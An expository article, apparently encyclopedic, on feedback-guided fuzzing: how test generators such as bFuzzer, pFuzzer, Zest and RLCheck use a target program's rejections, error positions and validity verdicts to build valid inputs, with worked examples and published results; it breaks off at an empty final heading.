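# Using a target's own rejections and error messages to guide automated testing

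## What a rejection is and what a test generator can learn from it

Automated software testing checks one program, the target, by giving it inputs produced by another, the test generator. The target may be a parser, a web service, a database or an AI model. Testers call this fuzzing when the generator produces inputs in large numbers and monitors the target for failures. Most targets check an input before doing anything else with it, and most of a typical generator's inputs fail that check. Each rejection carries some information about what the target would have accepted, and the generator can use that information to produce better inputs.

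In this kind of testing, the test generator repeatedly chooses an input, runs the target on it and reads the response. In the simplest version, the response doesn't affect the next choice, so later inputs are as random as the first. *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (2024) describes fuzzing without feedback as blind random testing and lists response codes among the signals that a test generator can use as feedback.

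### Acceptance, rejection and failure

An online form asks for a date in 2028, a leap year. A tester enters 28 February, and the form accepts it. The tester then enters 31 February, and the form shows an error message. This message is a rejection, and it is correct because that day doesn't exist. When the tester enters 29 February, the form crashes. The crash is a failure, the faulty behaviour the tester is looking for.

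Acceptance and rejection describe what the target did with an input, while failure is a judgement that it behaved incorrectly. Testers call the rule, program or person used to decide this the test oracle. The form would have failed if it had answered 29 February 2028, a valid date, with a polite "no such date", or if it had accepted 31 February. The manual of GCC, a widely used collection of compilers (programs that translate source code into machine code), counts both an error message for valid input and the absence of one for invalid input as compiler bugs.

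### Why testers discarded rejections

A crash is a failure whatever the input was, so an oracle that looks only for crashes needs no knowledge of dates, grammars or anything else. Early fuzzing relied on this. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) explains that the original method counted a program as failing only if it crashed or hung, so any error message counted as a pass. In 1990 Miller and colleagues fed random bytes to UNIX command-line utilities, and about one third of the programs crashed or hung, according to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026). Because random inputs exposed so many failures and took almost no effort to generate, testers had little reason to spend time on error messages.

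Random inputs rarely get past a program's first check. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) gives the example of a magic value, a fixed sequence of bytes that a file must contain. If the value is four bytes long, a random guess matches it about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and the code behind the check goes untested until then. Kirschner and Soremekun (2025), in *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation*, show the same effect on a toy program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and accepts only inputs written in one form. Random strings executed 0% of its code, while eight valid inputs executed 82%. Valid inputs can still miss bugs, however, and none of the eight triggered the program's division by zero.

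In *FuzzEval*, Hasan, Kozyreva and Hoque (2024) measured how hard it is to generate valid inputs. They ran general-purpose fuzzers for ten hours at a time against 13 cryptographic libraries that check a standard format for digital signatures. A separate program written from the standard checked every input, so their percentages measure conformity to the standard and only approximate the validity rate, the share of inputs that the target itself accepts. For one library, AFL, a well-known fuzzer, produced 24.58% valid inputs when it made small, systematic changes to earlier inputs, and 0.51% with that mode off. ISLA, an input generator that solves the format's constraints from a written specification, reached 100%, but it produced only 1.3 inputs per second and needed someone to write the specification first.

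### Coverage feedback and where it is unavailable

The field's main remedy has been coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that triggers a new path through the code and mutates it further. *Orion* (2025) describes this as learning the structure of valid inputs incrementally. In the date form, the first random string with two slashes might get past the format check and execute a new line of code, so the fuzzer would keep that string and mutate it.

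To see which lines run, however, the tester needs access to the running program. *Grammar-Aware Coverage-Guided Fuzzing with Grammarinator and AFL++* (Hodován and Kiss, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the tester compiles the target with special tools that insert reporting code. The tester can't do this to a service on someone else's servers or to a closed product that resists modification, and has only the inputs and the observable outputs to work with. This is called black-box testing.

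Coverage can also mislead where it is available. Hasan and colleagues found that it could misdirect fuzzers that had started from good examples or a format specification. A likely reason is that a malformed input counts as progress when it reaches a new branch of error-handling code. Validity feedback, which uses acceptance or rejection to choose later inputs, provides a signal that coverage lacks and requires only the target's response.

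### How much a rejection reveals

Responses differ greatly in how much information they contain. The table ranks four kinds of rejection by how much they usually contain, with the form's possible responses to 31 February 2028 as examples.

| Kind of rejection | Example | What the test generator learns |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | The form does not submit | Something in the input is unacceptable |
| Error code | "Error 12: invalid day" | Which class of check the input failed |
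| Position | A marker under the day field | Which part to change |
| Written reason | "February 2028 has 29 days" | Which rule applies, and often how to satisfy it |

A test generator can make progress even if all it learns from a rejection is exactly where the input went wrong. The method in *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (2020) trims the input back to that point and tries new continuations.

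Information theory puts a number on the first row of the table, the plain yes or no. If the target accepts a share $p$ of the inputs, and the tester knows nothing else about the next one, the average information in a yes-or-no answer is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The maximum is one bit, at $p = 0.5$, where the answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss. At $p = 0.01$ the two terms are 0.066 and 0.014, so an answer carries about 0.08 bits on average. About four fifths of that comes from the rare acceptances. Each acceptance carries $-\log_2 0.01$, or 6.6 bits, while each rejection carries only 0.014. For AFL's two validity rates in *FuzzEval*, the formula gives about 0.80 bits per answer at 24.58% and 0.05 at 0.51%. Testers who discarded bare rejections from a target that rejected almost everything therefore lost very little information per rejection.

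Suppose the target still accepts 1% of inputs but labels each rejection with one of four equally common error codes. The average information per response rises to about 2.1 bits. If the target instead reports which of ten equally likely characters caused the error, the average is about 3.4 bits. The gain depends on how much the response varies with the input, so a long error message that is the same for every rejection conveys no more than a bare rejection.

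Entropy also measures only how unpredictable a message is, and an unpredictable message can be wrong. *Well-Typed Programs Can Go Wrong* (Chaliasos, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) examined 320 fixed bugs in the type checkers of compilers for Java, Scala, Kotlin and Groovy. A type checker verifies that a program does not, for example, use text where it needs a number. In 18 of the bugs, the compiler's verdict on the program was right but its message was false or misleading. For one Kotlin program, the compiler reported two errors at once, one prohibiting the keyword "inner" at a certain spot and the other recommending adding it. A test generator that followed both messages literally would make no progress.

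### Three uses of a rejection

A test generator can use a rejection to steer towards accepted inputs, to locate the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs, or to find inputs that the target wrongly rejected.

Even one bit of feedback per input, valid or invalid, can do much to steer a test generator that pools it over many inputs. Maltsis and Winterer (2026), in *Typed Template Fuzzing*, built a tool called Typos that tests compilers and other programs with complex input languages. Typos takes a working program and replaces one expression with a new one of the same type, which it assembles from patterns such as "integer times integer". It judges whether the result is valid only by the target's exit code, the number that a program returns when it finishes, where zero means success. For each pattern, Typos counts the valid results $s$ and the invalid results $f$, and it represents the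 pattern's reliability as a $\text{Beta}(s+1, f+1)$ distribution, a curve over all success rates from 0 to 1. It chooses a pattern by Thompson sampling, which means that it draws one random value from each candidate's curve and takes the pattern with the highest value. A pattern with nine valid results and one invalid result has an average of 0.83, and one with the opposite record has 0.17. Typos will seldom choose the second pattern, but it still can, so a pattern that was merely unlucky at the start gets more chances.

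In six-hour runs, Typos reached a mean validity rate of 91.5%. When Maltsis and Winterer replaced the sampling with a uniform random choice of pattern, the rate fell by 40.6% on average. Typos also uses rejections before the main loop. It substitutes up to two constants at each candidate spot in the program, and if the target rejects either, it leaves that spot unchanged from then on. Removing this step lowered the rate by 25.4%, and making both changes lowered it by 53.2%. An answer that carries a fraction of a bit is weak evidence about one input, but evidence about a pattern accumulates because the same pattern appears in many inputs.

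A tester can locate the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs by trying values between a known accepted input and a known rejected one. The date form accepts 28 February and rejects 31 February, so testing the 29th and the 30th locates the boundary. One of those two tests also triggers the crash. Verdicts are hardest to predict near the boundary, which moves $p$ towards 0.5 and the information from each answer towards one bit. Most inputs have no natural order like the days of a month, but a program can still approach the boundary by deleting pieces of a rejected input until the target accepts what remains. *Input Repair via Synthesis and Lightweight Error Feedback* (2022) describes DDMax, a tool that works this way to recover damaged data. DDMax handles superfluous characters well but fails when a piece is missing or altered, because deletion cannot restore it.

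To find wrongly rejected inputs, a tester has to know in advance which inputs are valid. Chaliasos and colleagues recommend generating programs that are valid by construction, so that any rejection indicates a potential bug. In 163 of the 320 bugs they studied, just over half, the compiler rejected a correct program. In one case, the Kotlin compiler rejected a four-line program with an error saying that it could not infer a type, although the program contained the necessary information.

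Steering a test generator by the target's rejections can make it miss bugs, because the generator treats the target's decisions about what is valid as correct. If the target wrongly rejects 29 February, the generator learns to avoid leap days and never reports the bug. Wrong acceptances cause the opposite problem. *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* (2025) looked for parsers that were too permissive by checking the inputs they accepted against a reference grammar. MJS, a JavaScript engine, accepted the fragment "let a, b," with its stray final comma. A generator that learned only from MJS would treat that comma as correct syntax.

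### Bugs in the handling of invalid input

The main objection to steering is that the code which handles invalid input also has bugs, and a test generator that learns to avoid rejections stops exercising that code. The evidence for such bugs is solid. In the sample that Chaliasos and colleagues studied, invalid programs triggered 104 of the 320 bugs (32.5%), mostly crashes, faulty executables and misleading messages. The share for the whole front half of a compiler may well be higher, since the study left out lexers and parsers, which process malformed text first. However, the sample included only bugs that people had reported and developers had fixed, so the figure reflects what users ran into and can't be used to predict how many bugs a thousand invalid tests would find.

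GCC's bug tracker lists 14,374 reports of the compiler crashing on valid code and 4,271 of it crashing on invalid code, so invalid code accounts for a little under a quarter of the total. In 1,322 cases, the compiler correctly reported a mistake in the code and then crashed while trying to continue.

How much these bugs matter depends on the target. GCC's *Managing Bugs (Bugzilla and the Testsuite)* gives a rule of thumb that ranks crashes on invalid code and wrongly accepted code below crashes on valid code and wrongly rejected code. That order suits a compiler, whose users mostly write their own input and want it to work, but it suits a public web service much less, because a stranger can send malformed input on purpose.

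A tester can answer the objection by reserving a fixed share of the budget, say one input in five, for inputs that the target should reject. It helps if those inputs are nearly valid, because 31 February reaches the date form's calendar logic, while a string like "xq!7" fails the first format check. *API-driven Program Synthesis for Testing Static Typing Implementations* (2023) does this for compilers. Its generator normally combines types that fit together. To make a deliberately invalid program, it picks at least one type that does not fit, such as text where a method expects an integer. The rest of the program is well formed, so it reaches the type checker, and the tester knows beforehand that the compiler should reject it.

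A generator steered toward valid inputs will still produce some invalid ones, even if no share is reserved for them. Maltsis and Winterer excluded behaviour on invalid inputs from their study, and about 96% of the inputs from Typos were valid during their six-month campaign. But one of the bugs they reported was a crash during error recovery in slang, a tool for the hardware language SystemVerilog. After a misused operator, the parser inserted a stand-in for a missing name, and the stand-in crashed a later stage. Such invalid inputs are produced by accident and become rarer as the steering improves, which is a good reason to fix the share in advance.

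## Parsers: building a valid input from the point of rejection

A program's parser checks the structure of an input and converts it into a form the rest of the program can use. Most parsers read an input from start to end and stop at the first byte that breaks the format. If a test generator can tell where the parser stopped, it can keep everything before that point and change only the rest. Gopinath, Bendrissou, Mathis and Zeller built bFuzzer, a test generator based on this idea, and described it in *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback*. bFuzzer treats the target as a black box and needs no grammar of the input format or example files.

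### Three responses instead of two

bFuzzer works with a parser that gives one of three responses:

- **Complete:** the input is valid as it stands.
- **Incomplete:** the input isn't valid yet, but some continuation would make it valid.
- **Incorrect:** no continuation can make the input valid.

In JSON, a common text format for data, `[1]` is complete, `[1` is incomplete and `]1` is incorrect. A parser that reports only whether an input is valid rejects the last two alike. An "incomplete" response is more useful because it guarantees that the bytes so far can be kept and extended into a valid input. A language model's refusal does not reliably give that guarantee.

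bFuzzer starts from an empty input and appends a random byte. If the parser responds "incorrect", bFuzzer replaces that byte with one it hasn't yet tried at that position. If the response is "incomplete", it keeps the byte and appends another. When the response is "complete", it outputs the input and starts again. A response with only three possible values contains little information by itself. But each run adds only one new byte, so "incorrect" also tells bFuzzer the position of the error, provided that the parser checks each byte as it arrives.

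The paper's example is a program whose input format the tester doesn't know. bFuzzer first tries the byte f1 (in hexadecimal, where two digits stand for one byte), which the program rejects as incorrect. Other first bytes also fail until bFuzzer tries ff, which the program reports as incomplete. bFuzzer then tries ff 51, which is incorrect, and ff d8, which is incomplete. JPEG images start with ff d8, so a tester who recognises those bytes already knows what kind of file the program reads. The search later reaches ff d8 ff e0, a longer piece of a JPEG header.

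A byte has 256 possible values, so bFuzzer needs at most 256 runs per position, or $256 \times L$ runs for an input of $L$ bytes. A four-byte input therefore takes at most 1,024 runs, or about a second at a thousand runs per second. Blindly trying all $256^4$ (about 4.3 billion) four-byte inputs at that rate would take about 50 days. Each additional byte adds at most 256 runs for bFuzzer but multiplies the number of possible inputs by 256. Gopinath and colleagues compare the method to opening a combination lock one position at a time.

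### Late and imprecise responses

Many parsers read several bytes before they check any of them. Suppose the JPEG program reads two bytes at a time and compares each pair with a list of permitted markers. After ff d8, bFuzzer appends 23. The program responds "incomplete", but only because it has not yet received the second byte of the pair. bFuzzer keeps 23 and appends 49. The program rejects 49 and all 255 alternatives as incorrect. bFuzzer then backtracks by removing the last byte it kept, 23, and trying other values in its place. Once it has replaced 23 with ff, it can continue with e0.

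Backtracking still finds the valid input, but it has to try many more candidates. The table gives the maximum number for a four-byte input when the parser reports no error position, not counting the extra runs on incomplete groups of bytes.

| When the parser checks the input | Maximum number of candidates |
|---|---|
| After every byte | 4 × 256 = 1,024 |
| After every two bytes | 2 × 256² = 131,072 |
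| After all four bytes | 256⁴, about 4.3 billion |

The last row describes a parser that compares a four-byte magic value in a single step. bFuzzer has no advantage over blind guessing on such a parser. The paper suggests switching to a dictionary of likely values if backtracking by two bytes doesn't help.

An exact error position makes most of this backtracking unnecessary, because bFuzzer can cut the input back to that position and continue from there. However, parsers often report the start of the group they were reading, when the wrong byte may come later in the group, and a position that is off by one byte can do more harm than no position. In the paper's example, a parser rejects ff e1 and reports position 0, the first byte. Every marker on this parser's list begins with ff, so only the second byte was wrong. If bFuzzer treats the reported position as exact, it rules out ff as a first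 byte and can never produce a valid marker. Without a position, it would have kept ff and tried other second bytes.

To guard against this, bFuzzer can also try every two-byte combination at the reported position, up to 65,536 more candidates. This setting is off by default, and the paper advises against going beyond two bytes because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

Length fields cause a different kind of delay. Many parts of a JPEG file begin with two bytes that state how much data follows. Any two bytes form a legal length, and the parser then reports "incomplete" until enough data has arrived. bFuzzer rarely has to replace a byte here, but it still runs the program once for each byte it appends, and a two-byte length can require as many as 65,535 bytes. According to the paper, this is workable as long as the format has few such fields and the machine has enough memory.

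Programming languages add another obstacle because a tokenizer usually runs before the parser and groups characters into tokens, such as numbers, brackets and keywords. If the tokenizer reports an error only at the end of a token, bFuzzer can't distinguish a keyword with a wrong first letter from one with a wrong last letter. With an alphabet of 100 printable characters, it might then have to try up to ten billion five-character strings to find `while`.

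The paper proposes giving the tokenizer a trie, a tree that stores the known keywords letter by letter. The tokenizer can then report the first letter that fits no keyword, which reduces the maximum for `while` to 500 runs. But it still accepts any keyword anywhere. In C, a `do` loop needs a `while` after its body, but the tokenizer also accepts `if` there, and only the parser rejects it. bFuzzer then has to backtrack over whole tokens. The maximum number of runs becomes the size of the alphabet times the length of the longest token times the number of tokens. For a language with 15 tokens of up to five characters, that is $100 \times 5 \times 15 = 7{,}500$ runs. Adding the trie requires editing the target, which rules it out for black-box testing.

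### What the target must provide

For the method to work, the target must accurately accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones. It must also distinguish incomplete inputs from incorrect ones or, if it responds late, report the longest part of the input that was still valid.

If a target wrongly responds "incorrect", bFuzzer abandons the current prefix along with every valid input that begins with it. If a JSON parser wrongly rejected the minus sign, for example, bFuzzer would never generate negative numbers. A false "incomplete" is less damaging because bFuzzer can backtrack, but it may first append many useless bytes. The worst case is a target that merges "incomplete" and "incorrect" into one rejection and doesn't report the error's position. bFuzzer then can't tell a good first byte from a bad one, and the number of inputs it may have to try returns to $256^L$.

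Gopinath and colleagues argue that most parsers already meet these conditions, since text editors use parsers' error positions to jump to syntax errors. Their experiment doesn't test this claim, because they modified all five target programs to give bFuzzer the required feedback. The changes were small, between 1 and 61 added lines per program, plus a shared 53-line file for the trie.

### pFuzzer and the comparisons inside the parser

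bFuzzer's predecessor, pFuzzer, gets the same kind of information from inside the program. Mathis, Gopinath and colleagues (2019), in *Parser-Directed Fuzzing*, start from the observation that a parser compares each character with the characters it would accept. pFuzzer adds code to the target that tracks each input character and records every comparison made with it. When the target rejects the input, pFuzzer replaces the offending character with one from those comparisons.

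In one example, pFuzzer tests a parser for arithmetic expressions, starting with the letter A. Before rejecting this input, the parser compares A with the digits, an opening bracket, a plus sign and a minus sign. pFuzzer picks the opening bracket. After a few more rounds of appending and replacing characters, it produces `(2-94)`, which the parser accepts.

To build an input of $n$ characters, pFuzzer takes at most $2n$ runs if the parser checks only for valid replacements. For four characters, that is at most eight runs, compared with bFuzzer's maximum of 1,024. But pFuzzer's added code slows each run by a factor of about 100, so eight runs take as long as roughly 800 ordinary ones. On these rough figures, the slowdown cancels nearly all of pFuzzer's advantage.

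Comparisons can also be missing or misleading. Some parsers look up each character in a table instead of comparing it with anything. Others compare a character with a list of forbidden values, which pFuzzer can't distinguish from permitted ones. A tokenizer also breaks the link between comparisons and input characters, because the parser behind it compares tokens rather than the original characters. bFuzzer doesn't depend on how a parser reaches its verdict, so none of these problems affect it if the verdict is precise.

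Mathis and colleagues ran pFuzzer for 48 hours on each of five programs and compared it with AFL and with KLEE, a tool that works out inputs by solving the conditions along each path through the code. They repeated every run three times and reported the best one. AFL covered more code than pFuzzer on four of the five programs and generated about 1,000 times as many inputs. AFL also produced 91.5% of the tokens of up to three characters, compared with 81.9% for pFuzzer. But pFuzzer produced 52.5% of the longer tokens, compared with 7.5% for KLEE and 5% for AFL.

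AFL's coverage feedback doesn't help it find a word like `while`, because all five letters take the same path through the code, so a partly correct keyword adds no new coverage. pFuzzer can copy the whole word from the comparison that rejected the input. It also ignores any branch that the program executes after the last accepted character, so it doesn't reward inputs for reaching error-handling code.

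### How bFuzzer and pFuzzer compared

Gopinath and colleagues tested bFuzzer on the same five programs, which read INI configuration files, CSV tables, JSON, TinyC (a small subset of C) and a subset of JavaScript (MJS). The programs range from 191 lines of code for TinyC to 10,920 for MJS. Each tool had one hour per program, and bFuzzer used only printable characters. The table shows the number of different valid inputs and the branch coverage, which is the share of the program's branches that the inputs executed.

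| Program | Valid inputs, pFuzzer | Valid inputs, bFuzzer | Branch coverage, pFuzzer | Branch coverage, bFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INI | 6 | 3,869 | 56.1% | 59.76% |
| CSV | 9 | 132,514 | 58.04% | 58.04% |
| JSON | 13 | 2,222 | 13.66% | 16.46% |
| TinyC | 3 | 8,061 | 56.29% | 63.58% |
| MJS | 8 | 32,052 | 10.02% | 23.35% |

bFuzzer had higher coverage on four programs and tied on CSV. It did worse only on average input length, and only slightly: 6.67 characters against 6.88 on CSV, and 10.64 against 11.66 on TinyC. Its longest inputs were longer than pFuzzer's on every program.

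The counts of valid inputs exaggerate the difference. pFuzzer outputs a valid input only if it executes a branch that no earlier valid input has reached, so its count is low by design. The CSV program accepts any string, so its count doesn't measure steering. The INI program treats any string as a valid prefix, so bFuzzer never has to replace a byte. Only the results for JSON, TinyC and MJS therefore really test the method.

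On JSON and TinyC, bFuzzer also had help that pFuzzer lacked. The researchers added the trie to both programs for bFuzzer's runs but omitted it for pFuzzer's, because pFuzzer crashed with the trie present. The best evidence comes from MJS, where bFuzzer more than doubled pFuzzer's branch coverage even though the researchers left the tokenizer unchanged and added only six lines to the program.

Gopinath and colleagues attribute the result to speed and do not claim that black-box testing is better in general. They expect an optimised pFuzzer to be far faster than bFuzzer. One hour is also a short run for a tool whose original evaluation lasted 48 hours, although they saw few new inputs from either tool by the end. They measured coverage and valid inputs, so the comparison doesn't show which tool would find more bugs.

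Both tools have trouble finishing an input. A parser may accept one opening bracket after another, and each needs a closing bracket later. Among all sequences of $2n$ brackets that never close a bracket before opening it, only one in $n+1$ is balanced, or one in 11 for 20 brackets and one in 101 for 200. pFuzzer therefore favours short inputs with few open structures. bFuzzer discarded any input that reached 1,000 bytes and started again, which was practical because its runs took so little computation.

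### Repairing a rejected input

The same feedback can repair an input that already exists. For a tester, this is a way to turn a rejected input into a valid one that keeps most of its content. Paul, King and Shokri (2026), in *RepairFormer*, give the example of a JSON record with a missing colon:

`{"id": 17, "status" "active"}`

A tool that only deletes, such as DDMax, may return `{"id": 17}`, which is valid but omits the status. A parser that distinguishes incomplete from incorrect inputs allows a better repair. The input is incomplete up to the space after `"status"`, because a colon could still follow, and becomes incorrect at the next quotation mark. The repair tool can insert the colon at that boundary.

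The tool can find this boundary in few runs by using binary search, because once a prefix is incorrect, every longer prefix is incorrect too. It tests a prefix that ends halfway through the input, discards the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeats. This takes about five runs for the 29 characters of the example and about 15 for a file of 20,000 bytes. The boundary shows where the input became impossible to complete, but the original mistake may lie much earlier. For instance, an extra opening bracket may cause no error until the end of the file.

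FSynth, the tool in *Input Repair via Synthesis and Lightweight Error Feedback*, uses this distinction between incomplete and incorrect inputs to repair them. It repaired 624 of 806 invalid files (77%) and recovered 91% of the data, though it needed more program runs than DDMax. It was weaker on INI files and on S-expressions, the nested-bracket notation of the Lisp programming languages. INI is hard for any method of this kind if the parser treats every string as a valid prefix, as the parser in the bFuzzer experiment does, because then there is no point at which an input changes from incomplete to incorrect.

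Luo, Kirschner and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Data Repair without Format Specifications*, also treat the parser as a black box. They note that GitHub has some 26,800 JSON parsers and that implementations are inconsistent, so a repair that one parser accepts may fail with another. Their tool, εRepair, uses the parser's responses to guide a search through insertions, deletions and replacements.

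RepairFormer replaces most of that search with a language model trained on pairs of broken and intact files. It finds the boundary as εRepair does, then cuts out a window of text around it and marks the boundary there. The model writes a new version of the window, and the parser checks the whole file again. If the file is still invalid, RepairFormer keeps the change only if the boundary has moved further into the file.

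Paul and colleagues compared the tools on two sets of broken files, one from the εRepair study and one of their own. In the table, "repaired" is the share of files that the parser accepted after repair. "Recovered" measures how closely the repaired file matched the original, based on the number of single-character edits between them.

| Tool | εRepair files: repaired | εRepair files: recovered | RepairFormer files: repaired | RepairFormer files: recovered |
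|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDMax | 98% | 81% | 36.18% | 86.27% |
| εRepair | 97% | 92% | 87.91% | 94.03% |
| RepairFormer | 88% | 94% | 97.57% | 94.29% |

Taking both measures together, each of the two newer tools did best on the files from its own study. Paul and colleagues think RepairFormer probably led on their files because those files resemble its training data. They had damaged both sets in the same ways, with more double errors and cut-off files than in the εRepair set. The εRepair files are therefore the better guide to how RepairFormer handles unfamiliar damage. It repaired fewer of them than the search-based tool and took 7.16 seconds per file, compared with 3.87. On the files from its own study, RepairFormer was about five times as fast, mainly because εRepair's failed attempts ran until a four-minute limit.

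The parser's acceptance of a repaired file is also weak evidence that the repair restored the original content. RepairFormer repaired 99% of the cut-off TinyC files but recovered only 76.78% of their content. That loss is serious for the owner of a damaged file, but a tester can usually accept it because any valid input will exercise the code behind the parser. However, repairs that always delete the unusual parts will make the tests less varied.

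Bendrissou, Donaldson and Cadar (2026) use repair as part of fuzzing. Their method damages a valid input with random byte changes and then repairs it, so the result can differ more from the original than a cautious change would allow. According to Imperial College London, the repair step relies on a grammar. This makes the method unsuitable for undocumented formats, whereas bFuzzer and εRepair need only the parser's responses.

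## Input generators: tracking accepted and rejected inputs separately

An input that gets past the parser can still fail later checks. Apache Maven, a tool that builds Java software, reads its instructions from an XML file. It first checks that the file is well-formed XML, then that it contains the elements Maven expects. A tester can satisfy the first check by writing an input generator, a small program that assembles random inputs with the right structure, but the second check still rejects nearly everything the generator produces.

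### Discarded inputs in property-based testing

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) popularised input generators with a tool for the programming language Haskell. The programmer states a property that a function should always satisfy, and the tool checks it on 100 random inputs. Programmers call this property-based testing.

Many properties hold only under a precondition. In one of Claessen and Hughes's examples, a function inserts a number into a list, and the result should be sorted if the original list was. QuickCheck generates random lists, discards the unsorted ones and continues until it has tested 100 sorted lists or generated 1,000 candidates.

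If all the numbers in a list of length $n$ are different, only one of their $n!$ possible orders is sorted. The share of usable lists therefore falls very quickly with length:

| Length of list | Chance that it is sorted | Sorted lists expected in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 500 |
| 3 | 16.7% | 167 |
| 5 | 0.83% | 8 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.6 million | 0.0003 |

In one QuickCheck run, the insertion function passed all 100 tests, but 49 of the lists were empty and 32 had a single element, so only 19 tests could expose a fault that appears only in longer lists. In a similar run in the QuickCheck manual, 16 lists had two or more elements, and none of those tests inserted a number at the beginning or the end. Discarding inputs wastes time and skews the remaining tests towards the simplest cases, and the number of passed tests doesn't show this skew.

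Claessen and Hughes recommend replacing the precondition with a generator that produces only sorted lists. This is easy for lists but can take a lot of work for more complex formats, such as programs that a compiler must accept.

### Zest: mutating the generator's choices

In *Semantic Fuzzing with Zest*, Padhye, Lemieux and colleagues (2019) tried a simple XML generator on Maven, and only 0.09% of the generated documents passed the second check. At that rate, a yes-or-no verdict carries about 0.01 bits of information on average. Their test generator, Zest, controls the random choices that the existing input generator makes, so the tester doesn't have to write a better one.

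An input generator makes each choice by reading some random bits. To choose the length of a name, for example, it reads a byte and converts it to a number in the permitted range. Zest stores all these bits as a string of parameters. Replaying the same string produces the same input, and changing part of the string produces a related input. One of the paper's strings produces this document:

`<foo><bar>Hello</bar><baz /></foo>`

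If Zest changes the byte that determined the letter "f", the outer element might become `<Woo>`. The closing tag also changes, because the generator generates each name once and writes it in both places. If Zest reduces the number of inner elements from two to one by changing another byte, `<baz />` disappears and the rest stays the same. A fuzzer that mutates the text directly, as AFL does, would usually break a tag instead.

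A mutation can also leave the generator with too many or too few bits. Zest ignores any surplus and fills a shortage with pseudo-random bits. Every parameter string therefore produces well-formed XML if the generator is correct.

### Which inputs Zest keeps

After each run, Zest knows which branches of the program the input executed and whether the input was valid, invalid or a failure. It saves failures separately for the tester. It keeps any other input for further mutation if at least one of these conditions holds:

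- The input executed a branch that no earlier input had executed.
- The input was valid and executed a branch that no earlier valid input had executed.

The first condition is ordinary coverage feedback. The second needs its own record of the branches that valid inputs have reached.

Suppose Zest is testing Apache Ant, another build tool, and generates a file with a correct `<target>` element followed by an element that Ant doesn't recognise. If Ant processes the target before rejecting the file, the branches for targets count as covered. Later, Zest generates a valid file with a target. This file may not execute any new branches, in which case an ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer would discard it. Zest keeps it because no valid input had reached those branches before, and can then mutate a file that already passes both checks. Padhye and colleagues expected this to produce more valid inputs,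 which would reach more of the code behind the checks.

One of the bugs found in Ant shows what happens to an XML input at each stage. The file's top-level `<project>` element contains a `<target>` element and an `<augment>` element that has no `id` attribute.

1. At the syntax check, the parser finds that all the tags match and accepts the file. A file with mismatched tags would stop here.
2. At the semantic check, Ant looks at whether the elements form a proper build file. The `<foo>` document above would stop here. The file with the incomplete `<augment>` should stop here too, but the check overlooks the missing `id`.
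3. In the core logic, Ant uses the file to configure a task and throws an internal error.

Zest triggered this error in all 20 runs, after 99 seconds on average. AFL and QuickCheck each triggered it in two runs, after an average of about 106 and 20 minutes, respectively. Ant's developers fixed the bug after Padhye and colleagues reported it.

### Zest's results

Padhye and colleagues tested Zest on five Java programs: Maven, Ant, Closure (which optimises JavaScript), Rhino (which compiles JavaScript) and BCEL (which verifies compiled Java code). They compared it with AFL and a Java version of QuickCheck. They gave AFL a valid example file and a dictionary of keywords for each program. QuickCheck used the same input generators as Zest but no feedback. One of the researchers had written each generator in under two hours. They ran each tool 20 times on each program, for three hours per run.

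In the code that runs after the syntax check, Zest covered between 1.03 and 2.81 times as many branches as the baselines, with the largest gain on Maven. Together, the tools produced more than 95,000 failing inputs, which the researchers sorted by hand into 20 bugs. Zest found all ten of the bugs in the code after the syntax check, while QuickCheck found eight and AFL found five.

The paper also reports that Zest needed at most ten minutes on average to find each of these bugs. Each average includes only the runs that found the bug, and Zest found one of the Closure bugs in one of 20 runs.

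The other ten bugs were in the code that parses the input, and AFL found them with malformed files. Zest couldn't have triggered them, because its input generators never produce malformed files.

The experiment doesn't show how much the separate record of valid coverage contributed, because Zest differs from QuickCheck in using coverage as well as validity, and Padhye and colleagues did not test a version of Zest without that record.

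### RLCheck: learning from validity alone

Recording coverage slows down every run. To avoid this, *Quickly Generating Diverse Valid Test Inputs with Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Lemieux and colleagues, 2020) introduces RLCheck, which treats the target as a black box and learns only from whether the target accepts each input. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different choices, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually favours those with the highest rewards.

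The paper's main example is a binary search tree, in which each node holds a number, with smaller numbers to its left and larger ones to its right. The input generator picks numbers from 0 to 10. If the top node holds 2, the node to its left can only hold 0 or 1, so a random pick has at most an 18% chance of leading to a valid tree. Out of 1,000 random trees, only 20 were valid and had at least three nodes.

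RLCheck attaches a separate learner to each place where the generator makes a choice. One learner picks the numbers, and two others decide whether to add a left or right branch. Each learner considers a few relevant earlier choices, such as the number in the node above. For every situation $s$ and choice $c$, it stores the average reward $Q(s,c)$ and updates it after each complete input:

$$Q(s,c) \leftarrow \frac{n\,Q(s,c) + r}{n+1}$$

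Here $r$ is the reward for the new input and $n$ is the number of rewards already in the average. With probability 0.25 the learner chooses at random, and otherwise it makes the choice with the highest average.

If the reward depended only on validity, RLCheck could earn the maximum by producing the same one-node tree every time. Reddy and colleagues therefore set the reward at 20 for a valid input that RLCheck hasn't produced before, 0 for a repeated valid input and −1 for an invalid one. If a choice leads to a new valid input with probability $p$ and to an invalid input otherwise, its expected reward is $20p - (1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

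Reddy and colleagues compared three ways of summarising earlier choices for the learners, with 100,000 trees per run, and found that the highest validity rate need not give the most variety. The summary that included whether the learners were filling a left or a right branch led to the fewest valid trees of the three. But it led to the largest number of distinct valid trees, 36% more than the next best summary and ten times as many as random generation.

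They then ran RLCheck for five minutes at a time on Ant, Maven, Closure and Rhino, and measured variety by counting valid inputs with different execution traces. Two traces counted as different if the inputs executed different branches, or executed the same branches a clearly different number of times. RLCheck produced 1.4 to 40 times as many such inputs as the existing tools. It was weakest on Ant, the strictest of the four programs, because the learners can't find a good strategy until the target accepts something, and in some runs Ant accepted nothing.

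### Different inputs, similar behaviour

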